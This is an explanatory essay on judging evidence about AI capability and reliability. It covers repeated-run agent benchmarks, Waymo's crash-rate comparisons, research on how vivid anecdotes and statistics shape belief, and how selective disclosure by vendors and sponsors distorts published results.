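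Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks. One consists of 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other simulates an airline's customer service desk. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks, so they kept only the other 26. All the models were more accurate on those 26 tasks than on the full set, because some of their apparent failures had been mistakes in the answer key.

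Their measure of consistency starts with p, the share of the five runs in which a model succeeds on a task:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A model that succeeds on all five attempts at a task scores 1 for consistency, and so does a model that fails all five, because the measure is deliberately separate from accuracy. Three successes out of five give a score of only 0.04. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

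They also rephrased instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked models how confident they were. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Newer models matched their stated confidence to their success rate more closely. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the general ones.

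These results come from two benchmarks with one harness each, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The overall score depends on how much weight each component gets. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would look fine on average. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

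Humanity's First Exam, launched in November 2026, asks models easy questions repeatedly. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, scoring 92.4% for getting questions right every time. Across the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

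Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. This pattern is somewhat reassuring for a company that wants a model to process written forms, but not for one that wants it to count items in warehouse photographs.

Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). The winning entries will be selected because models fail them, so they won't be a representative sample of everyday use. They can still show where to run repeated tests.

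### Waymo's average and Waymo's incidents

Waymo's driverless taxis are a clear example of a good average alongside alarming failures. The company claims 82% fewer injury crashes, comparing 0.67 per million miles for its cars with 3.77 for human drivers. The rate for its cars comes from crash reports it must file with the federal road-safety agency. The rate for human drivers is an estimate that required Waymo to make several choices.

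Waymo started from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot between districts. It then raised the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo has to report minor crashes that a human driver might not, but Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit each city.

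Teoh and colleagues instead read the written accounts of crashes involving driverless cars and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about a fifth of the total. They did not adjust the figures for human drivers to account for unreported crashes.

| Injury crashes, freeways excluded | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
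| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Human rate in San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

The overall reductions are almost identical, although the rates behind them are very different. The human rate for San Francisco differs fivefold, partly because Teoh and colleagues used a wider region that includes Oakland. Two analyses with such different assumptions would be unlikely to both find far fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars if the advantage came only from one of Waymo's choices. However, both take the mileage from Waymo and the crashes from its reports to the federal agency, so gaps in either could distort both results. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for them.

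Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo responds that its cars were also in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a system "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

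Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, responded to the study by urging people to judge the technology on millions of miles of data rather than "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. That is good advice about injuries on city streets, but it doesn't help with California's freeway ban in November, because both comparisons exclude freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a meaningful comparison, so the regulator had no crash rate to compare with the incidents.

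The incidents also revealed problems that a crash rate would have missed. Driving into an active closure endangers the people working there even when nobody is hurt. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and that Waymo took corrective steps after the regulator responded with a restriction. A single recurrence is enough to refute the claim that those steps had solved the problem, however well the rest of the fleet was performing.

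The three cars are also stronger evidence of a common fault than three human drivers making the same mistake on different days, but weaker evidence of how often the mistake happens. Waymo's cars share their software, so an error in one is likely to recur in others that meet the same conditions. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them. Recalls address faults that many vehicles share, and a fleet can have such a fault while its average remains excellent.

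The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Suppose Waymo wanted to claim that its cars now drive into fewer than one in a thousand of the active closures they encounter. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 encounters in a row in which no car drove into the closure, all with the software it intends to put back on the freeway.

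## Do vivid cases sway people more than figures?

People don't always give a single case the weight it deserves under probability theory. In an experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), participants watched an interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. The researchers told some participants that he was typical of guards, told others that he was very untypical, and told the rest neither. Those who saw the humane guard thought better of guards in general than those who saw the brutal one, and being told that he was untypical made little difference. In a second experiment, an article about one woman's long stay on welfare lowered people's opinion of welfare recipients, even when they had read that most recipients leave much sooner than she did.

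Many psychologists took such results to mean that vivid information persuades better than dull information. Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the experiments on this and found little support for it as a general rule. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, added that vividness often has no effect on attitudes and can make them either more or less favourable. These reviews don't contradict the prison guard experiment, in which people ignored how the case had been chosen, because they might have done the same with a dull case.

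Whether anecdotes beat statistics seems to depend on how much people feel is at stake. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers. Anecdotes were more persuasive for severe threats, health topics and issues that affected the reader personally. Statistics were more persuasive for mild threats, topics other than health, and consequences that fell on other people. If the same pattern holds for AI, one story about a chatbot's dangerous medical advice could outweigh a good average score, while a manager buying software to sort invoices would be swayed more by the error rate.

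### What people remember a day later

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured how long the effects of stories and statistics last. For each of three invented products, participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. They knew at the start that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely. For one product, they saw a statistic, such as "4 of the 13 selected reviews are positive". For another, they saw one randomly chosen review with a story attached, such as a diner's account of stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third, they got no further information. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, and more accurate estimates improved their chance of winning $30.

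The statistics moved beliefs more at first, but a day later their effect had faded by 73%, compared with 32% for the stories. A story with 40% of a statistic's initial effect would therefore have had about the same effect as the statistic by the next day.

Most of the gap came from forgetting. In their 2022 working paper, Graeber and colleagues report that participants failed to recall the information in 73% of cases when it was a statistic and 39% when it was a story. When they did recall it correctly, the gap almost vanished. The gap grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six, which fits the researchers' explanation that people mix up similar pieces of information. If so, a vendor's table of thirty similar percentages will be especially hard to remember.

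Participants were right to give the single review some weight. For someone who starts with no idea how good a product is, one random negative review should lower the expected share of positive reviews from 50% to about 33%. A random sample with 4 positive reviews out of 13 should lower it to the same 33%, but later evidence should then change the estimate less. If the next ten random reviews are all positive, the estimate should rise to 85% after the single review and to 60% after the sample of thirteen. These calculations assume random reviews, so they don't apply to a case that somebody picked for its outcome.

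Stories still sway people to some extent after they learn that the stories are irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, showed 1,500 participants an analyst's verdict on each of several invented companies, sometimes with a story that supported it. Participants then learned whether the verdict was about a different company. If it was, they should have gone back to their starting estimate. Their estimates were still off by about 1 percentage point after a bare verdict and by 4.2 points after a verdict with a story. Participants were also more confident after the irrelevant stories, although less accurate. Roughly a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

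A shift of about four points is small and would rarely change a decision that wasn't already close. But the evidence behind it had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and the shift persisted in a version where participants knew from the start that the verdict was irrelevant. Someone who learns that a person secretly helped an AI system in an impressive demonstration should therefore expect to keep thinking slightly too well of the system.

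### From one answer to the whole model

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, asked people to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt a change. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task.

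They used the responses to build a statistical model of how people generalise. It predicts that people will revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. They also used it to score eight language models on how well people could predict their answers. If b is a person's estimate that the language model will be right, and α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one, each question contributes:

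- b, if the language model answers correctly
- α(1 − b), if it answers incorrectly

Vafa and colleagues then rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. Someone with these priorities should use the language model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.57. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, behind the much weaker Alpaca at 0.392. The researchers conclude that capable models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences, but the gap at 99% is tiny and the scores depend on simulated reactions.

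People may be overconfident because they expect an AI's different abilities to go together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people keep this expectation even after seeing evidence against it. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, people who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong.

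Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied the assumption that the same things are difficult for AI as for people. They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems, and it got 82% right. Its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found a problem, but participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest.

The researchers then showed each participant one of ChatGPT's results on another problem. A success raised expectations more if people find the problem hard, and a failure lowered them more if people find it easy. The researchers estimated by regression that the change in expectations differed between easy and hard problems by about 13 percentage points after a success and 5 after a failure. So a success on a hard problem distorted beliefs more than a failure on an easy one. Both reactions make sense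 for judging a person, since somebody who can't add two small numbers probably can't do algebra either, but they were wrong for this model, whose failures were spread evenly across easy and hard problems.

Newer models are far better at school mathematics, so the 82% is out of date. But the problems that are hard for AI still differ from those that are hard for people. OpenAI's Astra models have settled open mathematical conjectures but still miss some of the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam.

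Experience only partly corrects the mistake. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign 60 problems to either a person or an AI and showed them the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on that policy and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it everything. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

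Strange mistakes can also put people off a useful system. The same researchers studied a parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some answers in which it had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated all of these answers as equally useless, but some were understandable misreadings and others were bizarre. Among those who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones.

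### How people react to a record of errors

People may also lose confidence in a system because they see it make ordinary mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. In most of them, people forecast how well business students would do or how many airline passengers would leave each US state. They then chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a human's forecasts, usually their own, or to a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in every experiment. On average, human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student forecasts and 90–97% larger in the airline forecasts.

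In four of the experiments, people who had seen the model's past forecasts were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not. One of the four was a direct replication with 1,036 participants. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model every time, while seeing the human's larger errors reduced confidence in the human only once. Logg (2019) and two co-authors point out that the study is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though people often cite it as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general.

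A more recent experiment tested whether mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than mistakes on hard ones when people can see a longer record. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The researchers had planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

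The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's results, possibly because their participants saw a single result, while the bidders here saw all ten and a summary of the error rate. If so, telling people the total number of results removes much of the extra effect of a silly mistake, but the experiment did not test this directly.

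The bids also changed little with the error rate. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 50% makes each attempt worth 20 cents less to somebody who takes the record at face value and doesn't mind risk, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Some caution was reasonable, because ten diagrams are a small sample and participants had to write their own prompts, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

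### Weighing a vivid case

A strong reaction to a case is poor evidence that the case supports the claim, because the reaction may come from how easy the task would be for a person or from a story unrelated to the claim. Personal experience can also mislead. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, and experienced programmers have misjudged how much AI changed their own working speed.

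Throwing out vivid cases would also be a mistake. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture made a striking story, and it is conclusive because anyone can check it. Vivid detail doesn't change how probable a case is under each rival claim, but it can be a sign of selection, because people are more likely to share striking cases.

Figures fade from memory faster than stories, so it may help a reader who expects to decide next week to write the figure down next to the story. Graeber and colleagues found that a statistic kept more of its effect when they asked participants to imagine a typical review to go with it. An evaluator could do something similar by publishing a few randomly chosen transcripts alongside a benchmark score. The choice should be random because readers may generalise from an untypical case even when warned that it is untypical, as the prison guard experiment showed.

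It may also help to rewrite a case in neutral words before weighing it. In one of Musolff and colleagues' experiments, false stories that used more neutral language had no more lasting effect than bare verdicts. The researchers did not test whether rewriting a vivid story undoes an impression it has already made. Still, a neutral version makes it easier to see what is missing. For example, the Minecraft videos that spread after the release of GPT Astra could be described as "the model made a copy of a game from one prompt, after an unknown number of attempts by an unknown number of people".

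## What should be inferred when an interested party chose the evidence?

A neutral description of a vivid case leaves out who chose it and by what rule. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can leave things out. The arguer points out that this box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. If the buyer treats each such fact as if it had been found by chance, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make the buyer believe almost anything.

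Yudkowsky answers that the buyer should update on the whole event, which is that this arguer, following some rule, chose to mention the stamp. In the essay's simpler case, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

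| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 89% |
| Report any three heads, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

The report is worded the same way under all three rules. Under the top rule, each head doubles the odds, which gives 8 to 1. Under the middle rule, the report shows only that there were at least three heads, which happens 70% of the time even with the coin that favours tails. Under the bottom rule, the other seven flips must have been tails.

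In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that a listener's belief should rise as the arguer lists points and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then learns that no more are coming. By this reasoning, a reader's belief should drop sharply when a launch announcement lists five benchmark wins and then moves on to pricing.

Yudkowsky also warns against using the filter as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. People who already care about a dispute usually know their own side's best arguments, so an opponent's selective case gives them no reason to suspect that the opponent is hiding further facts that support their side. They should give the opponent's facts ordinary weight. People who are new to a question and have heard only one side should discount that side's evidence.

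### Why silence should give bad news away

Economists have a theory of how buyers should treat a seller who can hide facts but cannot lie about them. Suppose every AI vendor has run the same safety test, scored from 0 to 100, all scores are equally common, and readers know all this. If readers assumed that a silent vendor had an average score of 50, every vendor above 50 would publish. The silent vendors would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too, and the average for the rest would fall to 12.5. This continues until only a vendor with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

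Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version of this result for a salesman who earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can always show all the data, so his report never leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. But a rational buyer cannot be too optimistic on average, so the buyer's opinion must match the full data in every case, as if the salesman had disclosed everything that matters.

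The proof assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. Milgrom says the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of AI announcements can't verify this, because they rarely know which tests the vendor ran.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) cites later work by other economists that found full disclosure breaks down when the audience is unsure whether the sender has any information. In the safety-test example, if only half of the vendors have run the test, those scoring below about 41 can stay silent. Readers who reason perfectly will treat silence like a score of about 41, because many silent vendors have no score. Even if nine in ten vendors have run the test, those scoring below about 24 can stay silent.

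Developers can also omit results for innocent reasons, such as the infrastructure trouble behind OpenAI's 23 missing SWE-bench Verified problems. Sometimes the best performers are the ones that don't disclose their results. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites research in which restaurants with the top hygiene ratings did not post them, while those with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. The developer of a leading model may likewise leave out an easy benchmark that a weaker rival advertises.

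Some readers also fail to infer bad news from silence when they could. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed private information to receivers when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more trusting.

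A missing score is strong evidence of a bad result only when the vendor almost certainly has the number and has no other reason to withhold it. One example is a popular benchmark that costs little to run, which the vendor reported for its previous model but dropped for the new one.

### A vendor's best five of twenty

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to review only some of the seller's data. The seller then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown.

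Selection can also distort a vendor's benchmark table. Suppose two models are equally good, and the vendor of one compares them on 20 benchmarks. Chance makes the differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The vendor publishes only the five benchmarks where its model had the largest lead. The published lead will average about 2.4 points, although the true lead is zero and every published number is correct.

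Because the vendor picked the best five of 20 benchmarks, a reader should subtract 2.4 points from the published lead, which leaves nothing. A reader who took the five for a random sample would be badly misled, because a 2.4-point lead on five random benchmarks would be about 40 times more probable if the model were truly 2.4 points better than if the two models were equal.

The amount to subtract from a published lead depends on how many benchmarks the vendor ran, so the same 2.4-point lead can imply very different true leads.

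| Benchmarks run | Average lead on the best five if the models are equal | True lead implied by a published lead of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | −1.6 |

If the vendor ran 100 benchmarks and its best five showed an average lead of only 2.4 points, its model is probably the worse one. The correction also depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the best five of 20 would show an average lead of only 1.2 points if the two models were equally good, so a published lead of 2.4 would be evidence that the vendor's model is better.

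### When selection helps the reader

A selected sample can be more informative than a random sample of the same size if the reader knows how it was selected. In the example, the published average of the best five varies by about 0.6 points from one set of 20 benchmarks to another, while the average of five random benchmarks would vary by about 0.9. The selected five give some information about the other 15, because none of those scored higher than any of the five. Publishing all 20 would reduce the variation to about 0.4.

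*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares two evaluators who see the same number of results before making a decision, such as whether to approve a drug. One sees random results, while the other sees the highest results from a larger set and knows how large that set was.

The answer depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise follows a normal bell curve, extreme results bunch together, so selection helps the evaluator. The best of 20 normal draws varies only about half as much as a single random draw. If the noise is exponential, with a long tail of very high values, the best of 20 varies about a quarter more than a single draw, so selection hurts. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which lies between these two, selection makes no difference because it only shifts the result upwards by a fixed amount. The researcher then does the extra work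 of collecting more data but gains nothing, since the evaluator subtracts the shift.

Di Tillio and colleagues find that not knowing how many results the researcher chose from tends to hurt the evaluator, although a selected sample can sometimes still be better than a random one. Selection can even help an evaluator who is unaware of it. If the evaluator is too inclined to reject, inflated results lead to more approvals, and the benefit from the additional good products approved may outweigh the harm from the bad ones. A manager who already wants to buy would not benefit in this way.

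Haghtalab and colleagues reach a related result for single anecdotes. In their model, a sender has several true anecdotes, each equal to the truth plus noise, and can pass on only one. The sender wants the receiver to act somewhat differently from how the receiver would prefer to act. A receiver who knows the sender's leaning and the number of anecdotes can work out the average slant of the chosen anecdote and subtract it, so the sender cannot mislead the receiver on average.

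The sender and the receiver both still lose, because the sender ends up choosing extreme anecdotes, and the receiver's estimate may be less precise even after correcting for the slant. The loss of precision depends on the tails of the distribution. When anecdotes follow a normal distribution, a receiver does better with a sufficiently well-informed expert than with a like-minded friend who has only a few anecdotes, however much the expert's aims differ from the receiver's. With the Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, the friend is better once the expert's aims differ enough.

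If anecdotes follow a Laplace distribution in which a random one has a variance of 2, an expert who sends the most extreme anecdote from an enormous stock gives the receiver a corrected estimate with a variance of about 1.6. A friend who has two anecdotes and knows enough to send the one closer to the truth gives an estimate with a variance of 0.5. If AI demonstrations have fat tails, so that one attempt in many is spectacular, a frank colleague who has tried the system a few times may be more useful than the vendor's library of demonstrations.

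The sender can avoid the loss by committing in advance to a rule for choosing the anecdote. In the model, a sender who can make a binding promise chooses to send the most informative anecdote. For most ordinary distributions with many anecdotes, that is the one closest to the sender's best estimate of the truth. The sender also does better this way, because the slant never fooled the receiver. A vendor could do something similar by announcing, before it runs a test, that it will publish the median attempt or a random one. This works only if outsiders can tell when the vendor breaks its promise.

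### How true studies can create a false belief

The careful readers in these models know the selection rule. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) studies what happens to policymakers who ignore it. The paper examines the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising research favourable to smoking. Some of the industry's methods needed no false data, since it could promote independent studies that suited it.

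In the simulation, scientists compare a familiar treatment A, which works half the time, with a new treatment B, which works slightly more often. They share their results with each other and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no experiments and start out doubting B. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on real results, but only those that favour A. The policymakers treat every result as if nobody had selected it.

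A propagandist can mislead a policymaker by passing on only selected studies, even if every study is honest. Suppose treatment B's true success rate is 55%, and the only other possibility is 45%. Twenty teams each try B on ten patients. By bad luck, about five teams will see four successes or fewer. All 20 studies together would typically favour the true rate by about 55 to 1, but those five alone would favour the wrong rate by about 20 to 1. If the policymaker hears directly from two typical teams and gets the five unlucky studies from the propagandist, the combined evidence favours the wrong rate by about 14 to 1.

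Weatherall and colleagues found that, across a wide range of settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. Sharing other people's favourable studies was often more effective than funding new studies and publishing only the favourable results. Fraud was unnecessary, riskier and often less effective.

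The simulation shows that true studies alone can produce this outcome, but not how much they contributed to the actual history of smoking. The outcome also depends on the policymakers' failure to account for how the studies were selected. If they knew that the propagandist would pass on every unfavourable study and nothing else, five such studies out of 20 would not trouble them, because they should expect about that many if B is better.

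Weatherall and colleagues argue that journalists can unintentionally have the same effect if they try to be fair by giving each side equal space. Readers of a newspaper that pairs every AI success with an AI failure learn nothing about how often either happens, though the coverage may seem balanced.

### When critics choose the evidence too

People who want to embarrass a vendor select evidence just as the vendor does. In the benchmark example, a critic with the same 20 results could publish the vendor's five worst, making the model appear 2.4 points behind. A reader who saw both tables could take the midpoint, zero, which is the true lead. If the model were really 1 point better, the vendor's table would show a lead of about 3.4 points and the critic's a deficit of about 1.4, so the midpoint would be 1.

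The two distortions cancel, so the reader doesn't need to know how many benchmarks there were. The gap between the tables gives a rough idea of the number, since it would average about 3 points with ten benchmarks and nearly 5 with 20. The distortions cancel only if the noise is symmetric and both sides picked the same number of results from the same pool. A vendor choosing from 20 test runs and a critic choosing from a million users' screenshots have different pools, so the midpoint between their cases is meaningless.

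Readers learn even less when two opposing sides each select a single case. A vendor's video of a success and a critic's screenshot of a failure show only that the system sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, which is true of nearly every system people argue about.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out the facts. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, because it is enough to be suspicious of what a party leaves out. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition as follows: all the facts are disclosed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

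Rival AI vendors only partly meet that condition. If one model is worse at coding than its maker suggests, competitors have a strong reason to point it out. But if the answers to a popular benchmark have leaked into every vendor's training data, all their scores benefit, and they may all prefer not to mention it. Critics and customers would want it known, but they don't have the training data.

Adding informed parties doesn't always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing information is costly, each party may disclose less because others might do it, and the audience can end up worse off than with fewer parties. An outside tester might skip an expensive replication because it expects another laboratory to run it.

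Yudkowsky thinks that when a question has only two possible answers, two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer, because, as in a court, one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Disputes about AI often have more than two possible answers. When one side argues that an AI agent can replace programmers and the other that it is useless, neither has much reason to establish which tasks the agent handles well and how much checking it needs.

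### What medicine has measured

Medicine has the best measurements of how much selection distorts evidence, because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and send it the results. Researchers can therefore compare all the results with those published in journals.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, against what journals published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and three were published as negative. A doctor who read every published trial would have found 94% of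 them positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

A trial had a 97% chance of being published as positive if the FDA had judged it positive, and a 31% chance if it hadn't. A published success was therefore only about three times as likely for a trial that had really succeeded as for one that hadn't.

The distortion in the size of the benefit was much smaller. Pooled across the drugs, the benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the published trials and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by about a third. Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's results. Trusting the journals completely would have led a doctor to expect too much of the drugs, but a doctor who dismissed the whole literature as marketing would have wrongly concluded that they did nothing.

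Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them, so the figures cannot separate the companies' conduct from the journals'. The trials are also old. When Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, journals had reported nearly half of the unfavourable trials as unfavourable and had overstated the drugs' benefit by less. Rules requiring companies to register trials publicly and report the results had come into force in between, which may explain part of the improvement.

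Hidden trials are only one way sponsorship can matter. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Too few papers compared findings about side effects to show whether sponsorship affected them.

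The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss whatever causes the difference in results. For example, a sponsor can compare its product with a weak competitor, or choose an outcome on which the product is likely to do well, and still run the trial properly.

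The difference might also have an innocent explanation. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, in which case some of the extra favourable results are correct. Nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, so the review cannot separate this explanation from bias. A favourable sponsored result is better evidence for a product if the sponsor chose to test a promising product than if it chose a comparison that made the product look good.

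No AI regulator holds the results of every test that vendors run, so nobody can repeat Turner's comparison for AI. Outsiders can, however, rerun some of the published tests and measure how far their results differ from the published ones. The medical percentages don't apply to benchmark scores, since an extra benchmark run costs far less than an extra drug trial.

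## How far do vendors' figures depart from independent ones?

Outsiders who rerun a vendor's test under similar conditions usually get nearly the same score. The larger gaps come from differences in the test conditions and from vendors' choices about which results to publish.

### Rerunning the same test

Epoch AI's comparison on the GPQA-Diamond science questions covered eight models, each the best from its developer that Epoch had tested itself. The last column of the table, calculated from Epoch's standard errors, shows the smallest gap that would have been statistically significant.

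| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
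| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's and one was lower. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another tester that the company had endorsed, and this was also lower. No gap was significant.

Epoch's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, too large to reliably detect a small exaggeration. With a standard error of 2.5 points, Epoch's test would flag a score inflated by 3 points less than a quarter of the time, but would almost always flag one inflated by 10. The comparison is therefore good evidence against gross exaggeration on GPQA, but weak evidence against exaggeration of a point or two.

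Pooling the models helps a little. The seven self-reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1 point, so an average inflation of much more than 3 points is unlikely. Most of Epoch's standard error allows for chance in which 198 questions the benchmark contains, but the developers and Epoch used the same questions. If developers published their models' individual answers, outsiders could compare them with Epoch's question by question and detect smaller gaps.

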